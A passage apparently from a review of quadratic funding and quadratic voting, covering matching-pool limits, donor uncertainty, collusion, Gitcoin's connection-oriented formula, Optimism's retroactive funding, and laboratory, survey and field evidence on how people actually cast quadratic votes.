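The sponsor's bill grows with the square of the number of donors, and the proof assumes that donors ignore who pays it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if an equal tax on everyone covers the bill, and people can also pay to reduce a project's funding, funding will stop when another dollar would still be worth two dollars to the group. They expect the problem to be much smaller if people can't pay to reduce funding and most projects benefit only a small part of the population.

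A sponsor with a limited pool has to pay less than the formula requires. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied two rounds at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software. The rounds lasted 19 and 16 days, but in the main categories the matching funds required by the formula reached the size of the pool in less than four days. From then on, projects were competing for a fixed sum.

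For this case, Buterin and colleagues propose giving each project a fraction α of what the quadratic formula would give it, plus a fraction 1 − α of what its donors gave. With α at one-half, the four donors' project gets 8 + 2 = $10. In a large group, people stop giving to a project when another dollar for it is worth about 1/α dollars to the group as a whole. Every project is then underfunded to the same degree, so moving money between projects wouldn't help, and the division is approximately the best use of a limited pool.

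The approximation is poor for small projects. If n people give equal amounts, the formula implies that another dollar is worth a combined n/(αn + 1 − α) dollars to them. At α = 0.1, that is $3.57 for a project with five donors and $9.91 for one with a thousand, so moving a dollar from the smaller project to the larger would add more than $6 of value. Pasquini finds that such gaps grow as the pool shrinks relative to what the formula requires.

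Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proposes dividing only the pool, in proportion to what the quadratic formula would give each project, and keeping the donations for later rounds. The paper concludes that this makes another dollar equally valuable for every project, but its proof contains a mistake. The equations require another dollar for each project to be worth more than the weighted average across all the projects, by the same positive amount, which is impossible because not every project can be above average.

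The conclusion fails in a simple case. Suppose that projects A and B have separate supporters, and that any given amount of funding is worth twice as much to A's supporters as to B's. The value of funding rises with its square root, and the pool is only $100,000, far less than both projects deserve. The best division gives A $80,000. Under Pasquini's rule, when every supporter gives what is best for them, A gets only about $61,000, because the more of the pool A already has, the less is left for its supporters to win.

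Gitcoin divides its pool in nearly the same way, though its projects also receive the donations themselves.

### When donors don't know what others will give

A donor's best gift usually depends on everyone else's gifts. Buterin and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's preferences. Freitas and Maldonado show that the results rely heavily on this assumption, although Buterin and colleagues write that they don't. When donors are uncertain about one another's preferences, quadratic funding gives a project exactly the right amount only in special cases. It can't do so if the project has some chance of deserving money and some chance of deserving none.

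The four donors who value funding at 2√F are one of the special cases, because each does best to give $1 whatever the others do. Suppose instead that three donors value funding at 4 ln F dollars (ln is the natural logarithm). The fourth is equally likely to value it the same or three times as much, and only the fourth knows which. The efficient amount of funding is $16 if the fourth donor values it the same and $24 if the fourth values it three times as much. If all four give what is best for them given what they know, the project gets about $14.50 in the first case and $26 in the second.

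The three have to pick one gift for both cases, so it is too small in one and too large in the other. The average loss is about 8 cents, compared with 40 cents if the sponsor, knowing only the odds, paid $20 in either case.

The comparison can reverse in larger groups. Freitas and Maldonado calculate losses for up to 200 people, each equally likely to be one of two types, one of which values the project twice as much as the other. If a project's value rises with the logarithm of its funding, the advantage of quadratic funding over a sponsor who knows only the odds gradually disappears. If the value of extra money falls faster than that, quadratic funding loses nearly four times as much as the sponsor at 200 people, though the loss in dollars is shrinking. If it falls much more slowly, quadratic funding loses only about a quarter as much as the sponsor.

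This result is weaker than Lalley and Weyl's, in which the inefficiency of quadratic voting disappears as the electorate grows. But in Freitas and Maldonado's model, all donors give once, at the same time. Showing donors a running total, as Buterin and colleagues suggest, would remove some of the uncertainty.

### Donors who help one another

Buterin and colleagues call collusion and fraud the central weaknesses of quadratic funding. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a project that hands the money back to them, and α is 0.1. The matched part comes to $1 million, or $10,000 each. Buterin and colleagues expect such a group to fall apart, because a member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 of the $10,000.

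This defense depends on the low match. At full quadratic funding, each member would receive $100,000, and a member who gave nothing would lose $1,990 to save $1,000. A person with 20 false accounts has no accomplices who could withhold their contributions, and would double their money even at α = 0.1.

Milder forms of cooperation are harder to classify. Pasquini found that when Gitcoin project teams gave to other projects, at least a fifth of those gifts were reciprocated. The teams could be trading favors, or they could be people in a small field supporting work they admire.

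Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that quadratic funding also overfunds projects when donors merely care about each other. The original proof assumes that donors count only their own benefit. Suppose the four donors who each value funding at 2√F give the others' benefits a third of the weight they give their own. Each then gives $4 instead of $1, and the project receives $64 instead of $16. That funding is worth $64 in total to the four donors, so the net gain falls to zero.

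When the pool is fixed, money that goes to a close-knit group leaves less for other projects. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily. One said that projects with many friends in the community could "slightly farm the mechanism".

Their alternative, *connection-oriented quadratic funding*, changes how the subsidy is calculated. In the original formula, every pair of donors adds twice the square root of the product of their gifts to the subsidy. Four donors of $1 make six pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a subsidy of $12. The new formula uses pairs of groups instead. For each pair, the organizer totals the gifts from people who belong to the first group but not the second, does the reverse for the second group, and takes twice the square root of the product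 of the two totals. A person who belongs to several groups counts partly in each.

| How the organizer groups four donors of $1 | Subsidy before scaling to the pool |
|---|---|
| Each in a separate group | $12 |
| Two groups of two | $4 |
| All in one group | $0 |

Gitcoin doesn't know who its donors' friends are, so it treats the donors to each project as a group. A project's match therefore depends on which other projects its donors support, and someone who gives to only one project attracts no match for it. One round manager liked that this encourages people to give more widely. Another objected that it penalizes people who reach the same conclusions independently.

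Between late 2023 and the paper's publication, round managers chose the new formula, or a blend of the two, in 32 of 38 rounds (84 percent; the 89 percent in the paper's abstract matches the share of the money). All eight interviewees thought the new formula distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 donors in five groups, with one project and no limit on the subsidy. The new formula did at least as well as quadratic funding at every level of concern for others that they tested, even when the recorded groups didn't match the people donors cared about. The simulation leaves out the competition for a fixed pool that caused the complaints at Gitcoin.

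The formula in use has no proven protection against collusion. An earlier version guaranteed that if every member of a group gave x dollars more, the subsidy would grow no faster than the square root of x. But Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the awards were nearly equal, and Miller and colleagues gave up the guarantee to fix this.

Colluders can get around part of the current version. If four of them each give $1 to their shared project and $1 to another project, a different one for each colluder, the shared project's subsidy is $6 before scaling, compared with nothing if they had given only to the shared project. The evidence for the formula also comes from people with ties to it. Weyl helped invent quadratic funding, and one of the three researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the current version.

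### Dividing a pool with credits

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, has used quadratic votes to divide money directly. Its retroactive funding rewards projects for work they have already done. In the first round, in autumn 2021, 22 selected voters called badge holders divided $1 million among 58 projects. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*, the median award was $14,670.

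The badge holders spent credits, and nobody donated money. To find a project's share of the pool, Optimism took the square root of the credits each voter gave it, added these up, and divided by the total for all projects. Unlike quadratic funding, this rule didn't square each project's sum.

No efficiency theorem covers this rule. The theorems about quadratic voting apply to choosing a single option. The quadratic funding theorem requires the squaring step that this rule omits, a subsidy that can grow as needed, and donors who give up their own money for their own benefit. The badge holders divided a fixed pool based on what they judged projects had done for everybody. Hylland and Zeckhauser's scheme does turn credits into amounts, but it does so over repeated rounds, and Optimism's vote had only one.

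The rule makes awards more equal than voters ask for. If every voter puts 70 percent of their credits on one project and 30 percent on another, the projects get about 60 and 40 percent of the money. Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021) notes that the top project received only three times as much as the 25th, while the ratio in a comparable Gitcoin round was more than five. He attributes this to the rule not squaring each project's vote total, and suggests adding that step. The two projects in the example would then split the money 70–30.

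The rule also favors voters who spread their credits. Suppose that 11 badge holders put all their credits on one project and the other 11 divide theirs evenly among 25 other projects. Each member of the second group casts five times as many votes in total as a member of the first, so the first group's project gets a sixth of the money instead of half. Squaring each project's vote total before dividing the money would bring that project's share back to half in this case too. The quadratic funding theorem still wouldn't apply, because the pool would be fixed and the voters would be spending credits rather than their own money.

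Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, tested the rule against seven properties and found that it satisfied two. More support for a project never reduces its award, and two groups of voters who would separately reach the same division still reach it when combined. But the rule can choose one division when every voter would prefer another, and a voter can get a result they prefer by not voting.

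Dividing money in proportion to quadratic votes also rewards exaggeration. Suppose three voters want to give one of two projects 70, 40 and 30 percent of the money. If they all vote honestly, that project gets 48.3 percent. If the first voter claims to want 80 percent, it gets 50.2 percent, which is closer to the 70 percent that voter wants.

The rule also fails Briman and colleagues' test for "social welfare", which measures how far the final division is from the divisions on the ballots. A ballot doesn't show what a project is worth to anyone, so the test doesn't measure efficiency in the sense of the theorems.

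They recommend a rule based on medians. It adds artificial ballots to the real ones, takes the median for each project, and adjusts the artificial ballots until the awards use up the pool. In their simulations with ballots from Optimism's fourth round, this rule was harder to manipulate than those that Optimism had used. In another simulation, each ballot was an even mix of a "true" division and random noise. The quadratic rule and a simple average came closer to the "true" division than the median rule did, though the differences were often small. Optimism had already dropped the quadratic rule, using an average in its second round and medians in the next two.

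Buterin also found a problem in the first round that a different formula wouldn't solve. One nominee, ethereum.cn, publishes technical material in Chinese, and he thought almost none of the badge holders knew enough to judge it. In a yes-or-no vote, a voter who knows nothing about the question can abstain without favoring either side, but when voters divide a fixed pool, skipping a project lowers its share. Buterin called this a flaw in the design and had no good solution.

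## What experiments and real uses have shown

The theorems describe voters who buy exactly the number of votes that maximizes their own payoff. Researchers have used laboratory experiments, online panels and surveys to test whether people behave this way, and a few organizations have made real decisions with quadratic votes. The relevance of each case to the theory depends on the currency and the number of decisions. An experiment in which people pay money for votes on one question bears on Lalley and Weyl's equilibrium proof, while a ballot of four questions with expiring credits bears on the argument for fixed budgets. Success in one provides little evidence about the other.

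### Money in the laboratory

Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, ran the most direct test of the money version. They put 250 people from two Zurich universities in groups of three or eleven. In each round, a group chose between two options, and each person learned privately which one they favored. Three-quarters of the time, a person gained 10 points if their side won and lost 10 if it lost. Otherwise they gained or lost 70 points, worth about 4.70 Swiss francs in the larger groups.

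People could buy up to ten whole votes, at a total price equal to the square of the number they bought, and each received the average of what the others paid. For twenty rounds they used both quadratic voting and majority rule. Then each group chose one of the two for another twenty rounds.

The table shows how those that chose quadratic voting did in the later rounds. "Share of the possible gain" is 100 percent if the side with more at stake always wins, zero if a coin toss decides, and −100 percent if that side always loses. The majority-rule figures assume that everyone votes for the side they favor. In practice, only 0.7 percent of votes under majority rule went against the voter's own side.

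| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 11, higher price | Groups of 11, lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of v votes, in points | 2v²/3 | 2v²/3 | v²/3 |
| Votes bought with 10 points at stake (predicted) | 1.6 (1) | 1.7 (1) | 2.3 (1) |
| Votes bought with 70 points at stake (predicted) | 4.4 (5) | 5.2 (5) | 5.8 (7) |
| Share of the possible gain, quadratic voting | 93% | 89% | 85% |
| Share of the possible gain, majority rule | 79% | 71% | 71% |

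Quadratic voting did clearly better than majority rule in all three settings, but it fell short of the 100 percent or nearly 100 percent efficiency that the theory predicts. In the larger groups, expected inefficiency was 5 to 8 percent under quadratic voting and about 14 percent under majority rule.

The gain came from rounds in which a majority with little at stake faced a minority with more. Majority rule always picks the wrong side in these rounds. Quadratic voting recovered about half of the possible gain.

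### Votes rose with the stakes, but not in proportion

People with 70 points at stake bought only about 2.5 to 3 times as many votes as people with 10. Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, their spending was roughly proportional to their stake, as Kaplow and Kominers had suggested it might be. This has the same effect on votes as a cubic price, which favors the side with more people.

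For example, suppose two people with 70 points each at stake face nine people with 10 each. The pair should win, since their stakes total 140 points against 90. At the higher price, the predicted purchases give them 10 votes to 9. With the average purchases people actually made, they would lose by 10.4 to 15.3.

Splits like this are uncommon in groups of eleven, so the result was still good. Goeree and Zhang calculate that the larger groups would have got at least 96 percent of the possible gain if everyone had bought the average number of votes for their stake. Most of the shortfall therefore came from people with the same stake buying different numbers of votes. Weyl's formula for voters who misjudge their chances describes this kind of loss.

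The experiment also tested whether voters notice marginal pivotality, which is about half as large in a group of eleven as in a group of three. At the same price, people in both groups bought about the same number of votes. They responded to price but seem to have ignored group size. Goeree and Zhang's statistical model fits the data best when it assumes that people overestimate small chances of being decisive, but the design gave neither side a reason to overestimate more than the other.

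Eighteen of the twenty groups of eleven chose quadratic voting for the later rounds, compared with four of the ten groups of three. People with little at stake earned more under quadratic voting than they would have under majority rule, partly because of the refunds. People with a lot at stake gained in the small groups, but in the large groups they broke even at the lower price and lost at the higher one. The theory had predicted gains for both.

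The two options were equally popular on average, so the experiment didn't test the case where Lalley and Weyl's proof depends on a rare extremist. Everyone also knew how likely each stake was, and the sums were too small for differences in wealth to matter.

### A better-informed voter, and a raffle

Liang ran an online experiment with money to test a case where quadratic voting should, in theory, do worse than majority rule. Each group had two taxpayers and one official, who sometimes had an opportunity to steal from them and was the only one who knew when. The group voted on whether to hold an audit, which prevented theft but was wasteful if there was nothing to steal. The official had the most reason to buy votes against an audit exactly when the taxpayers needed one.

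In an experiment on votes to audit officials, quadratic voting did about as well as majority rule. Some officials bought few votes against audits that would have cost them money, and some voted for the audits. The same three people played many rounds together and saw the vote totals after each, so Liang suggests that officials may have hoped for favors in return. If so, the result is only mildly reassuring about referendums, where a corrupt official has no such relationship with millions of taxpayers. Six of the nine groups preferred majority rule when they could choose.

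In 2014, the economists Juan Camilo Cárdenas, César Mantilla and Román Zárate ran a classroom experiment in which voters bought votes with tickets for a raffle of a Colombian national soccer jersey. The tickets were a currency between money and credits. Unspent tickets still had value after the vote, as dollars do, so the experiment tested the argument for money. But it produced only two independent observations, and Goeree and Zhang note that this is too few to draw any conclusions about efficiency.

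### Credits over four propositions

Casella and Sanchez's study of four Californian ballot proposals is the best evidence on fixed budgets. They asked 647 Californians, recruited online, how they would vote on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. Each person then divided 100 points among the four proposals according to the importance of each.

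Half of the participants then used the simplified quadratic ballot, which let them cast either four ordinary votes or fewer, heavier ones. The other half used *storable votes*, a method Casella proposed in 2005. In this version, each person had one regular vote on every proposition and one bonus vote to add wherever they liked. Bonus votes add up linearly, so a second one on the same proposition would count as much as the first. To make the choices matter, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organization working for any proposal that passed.

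Both methods gave the same four results as majority rule. On immigration, the closest question, the proposal failed by 136 people to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 votes to 124.4 under the quadratic ballot.

One election of each kind is little evidence of how often the methods would differ, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 more for each method. For each one, they drew a new electorate at random from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and counted the votes again. They measured the quality of the outcomes by adding up the points of the people on the winning side of each proposition, and expressed the total as a share of the possible gain, as in the Zurich experiment.

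With the votes that participants really cast, the quadratic ballot got 98 percent of the possible gain, against 95 percent for majority rule in the same simulated electorates. Storable votes got 80 percent against 72 percent. The samples differed by chance in how well majority rule did, so the fairer comparison pools all the participants and assumes how they would have voted under each method. These are the averages over three such assumptions:

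| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Simulations in which a minority won at least one proposition | – | 18% | 34% |
| Of those, simulations in which the voters lost overall | – | 14% | 13% |

The ranking favors the square price, but the differences in the first row are not statistically significant. They also don't isolate the effect of the price, because storable votes included a regular vote on every proposition and the quadratic ballot didn't. When Casella and Sanchez added regular votes to the quadratic ballot, its share in the pooled simulations fell from 97 to 95 percent, close to the share for storable votes.

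Participants concentrated their votes more than the theory recommends. Forty percent chose the single heaviest vote and gave up their say on the other three propositions, but the theory recommends this for only 24 percent, given the points they had assigned. According to Casella and Sanchez's statistical model, people tended to choose the heaviest vote once their top issue had about a third more points than the next, whereas the theory recommends it only when the top issue has more than twice as many. Only about half of the participants followed any such rule, and the rest chose a type of vote more or less at random.

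Casella and Sanchez measured benefits in a way that favors fixed budgets. Giving everyone 100 points assumes that each person's priorities deserve the same total weight, which is the main point in dispute between fixed budgets and money. The study can therefore show whether people's votes match their own priorities, but not whether equal weights are right.

### Surveys

Quadratic voting has a simpler use in surveys, where it can measure how strongly people feel. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, compared it with the Likert scale, a row of answers from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". They surveyed about 3,200 American voters on ten policies, including gun background checks, abortion and the minimum wage. A third used a seven-point Likert scale, a third spread 100 hypothetical credits over the ten policies, and the rest did both.

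Completion rates were nearly the same, at 68 percent for the Likert scale and 65 percent for the other two groups, even though people with credits first had to watch a 90-second introduction. Those who used only credits spent about 30 seconds longer voting and revised their answers about five times, compared with once on the Likert scale.

On the Likert scale, many answers clustered at the two ends. With credits, the answers to most questions were closer to a bell curve. Quarfoot and colleagues see this as a sign that scarcity makes people weigh their opinions, but the budget alone would produce some of this change. With 100 credits and ten policies, nobody can cast more than about three votes on every policy, so people who would have ticked the extreme answer ten times have to appear more moderate on some policies.

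Their better evidence comes from a final question that asked people to tick the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. The number of votes a person had bought helped predict what they ticked, even among people who gave the most extreme Likert answers. Votes also showed differences that the Likert answers did not. Hispanic and non-Hispanic respondents gave similar Likert answers about deporting illegal immigrants, but quadratic votes showed more strong opponents among Hispanic respondents and more strong supporters among non-Hispanic respondents.

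The software came from Collective Decision Engines, a company that Posner and Weyl founded with one of the paper's authors. The credits were hypothetical and the survey decided nothing, so it couldn't test whether quadratic voting leads to good decisions or how people vote when they are trying to win.

In *I Can Show What I Really Like*, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments, one on public opinion and one on product design, comparing people's survey answers with choices that had real consequences for them. Answers given through quadratic voting matched those choices more closely than answers on a five-point Likert scale did, provided that people had enough credits.

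Long lists make quadratic ballots harder to fill in. In *Organize, Then Vote* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared a plain list with an interface that has people sort the options before voting, in a laboratory study with ballots of 6 and 24 options. People who sorted first spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less. The difficulty of long lists is a problem for fixed budgets, because a list long enough for voters' concerns to average out may be too long to fill in carefully.

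### Legislators, residents and a website

In April 2019, the Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives had about $120 million in spending requests and $40 million to spend. Because each legislator had a reason to say that their own bill mattered most, Chris Hansen, who chaired the appropriations committee and has a doctorate in economics, gave each of them 100 tokens to vote with. Casting n votes for a bill took n² tokens, so a legislator could cast ten votes for one bill or five for each of four (Marginal Revolution, *Quadratic Voting in the Field*, 2019).

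Each legislator had a fixed budget for a single ballot on many bills. According to Liang, the legislators reported that this gave them a better signal of their priorities than the previous year's method. That is the opinion of the people who ran and took part in the vote, and it can't be checked because nobody separately measured what each bill was worth to each legislator.

Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, a government contest for projects that serve the public, has given members of the public 99 credits each to spread over the entries. The total was set at 99 to encourage voters to support more than one entry. Ten votes for a favorite would cost 100 credits, so a voter can cast at most nine for one entry, which costs 81 and leaves 18 credits to use on others. The votes help to narrow the field. Here again, voters have many options and a budget that expires.

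In Harlem, New York, residents used an online quadratic ballot to rank proposals for spending small sums. One $1,000 proposal, for example, received 136 votes. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* concludes that the method can be secure and practical for consulting residents, and that organizers' main task is to make sure people can access and understand the ballot. RadicalxChange promotes quadratic voting, and its conclusion is about how smoothly the ballot ran, not whether the money went to the proposals residents valued most.

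LessWrong, where Demski raised his objections, has used quadratic voting to pick its best writing. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* describes a plan to give about 500 established users 500 points each to spend for or against some 75 nominated posts, with the top 25 to 30 going into a book. The first vote on a post would take 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so 31 votes would take 496 points.

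The plan's author guessed that any rising price would do about as well. Lalley and Weyl's theorem contradicts this, but the chosen price happens to fit the theory. If the nth vote costs n points, people who buy whole votes end up with a number of votes proportional to how much they value the outcome, rounded down.

A reader found a more serious problem in the rule for choosing the winners. If everyone spread their points evenly, each post would get about 1,800 votes, so a post with 7,000 would be sure of a place. Its supporters would do better to move their points to a post near the cutoff. If many of them did so, a post that nearly everyone loved could end up with too few votes. Colorado's legislators had the same incentive to shift support away from bills that were sure to get money. None of the efficiency theorems covers a vote that picks the top 25 options out of 75.

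Another reader, who described himself as an expert on voting methods, was skeptical of quadratic voting in general but called the review "nearly the ideal use case" for it. He expected few factions, and the voters were engaged and respected one another. The site held the vote in January 2020 and has held yearly reviews since. The plan included a short survey about the process but no independent check on whether the chosen posts were the ones users valued most.

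### Which assumptions the evidence bears on

The studies support the theory's premise that people who care more cast more votes, but not its stronger premise that votes are proportional to values. The departures from proportionality went in opposite directions. In Zurich, where people paid money for votes on one question, the numbers they bought were more similar than proportionality predicts. In California, where people had a fixed budget, they put more of it on their favorite question than proportionality predicts. However, the Californian ballot offered only four ways to divide the votes, so some of that concentration may come from its design.

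The evidence on efficiency is strongest for the money version in groups of up to eleven, where the two sides were evenly matched and the experimenters knew everyone's stake. An experiment with whole votes and eleven people can't show whether anyone in a large electorate would bother to buy a thousandth of a vote.

None of these studies or ballots tested savable credits. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on storable votes by Casella, Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey, which Goeree and Zhang cite. People faced a series of decisions and could keep votes for later ones, and the results confirmed the prediction that groups could do better than under majority rule. People can evidently save votes for decisions they care about, but those votes had a linear price, so the experiments don't show that a quadratic price gives the efficient result.

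A direct test would be feasible. An experimenter could assign people stakes in several dozen decisions, then have some groups vote with credits that carry forward, others with credits that expire, and others with money. The experimenter would know every stake and could therefore calculate how much of the possible gain groups achieved under each system.
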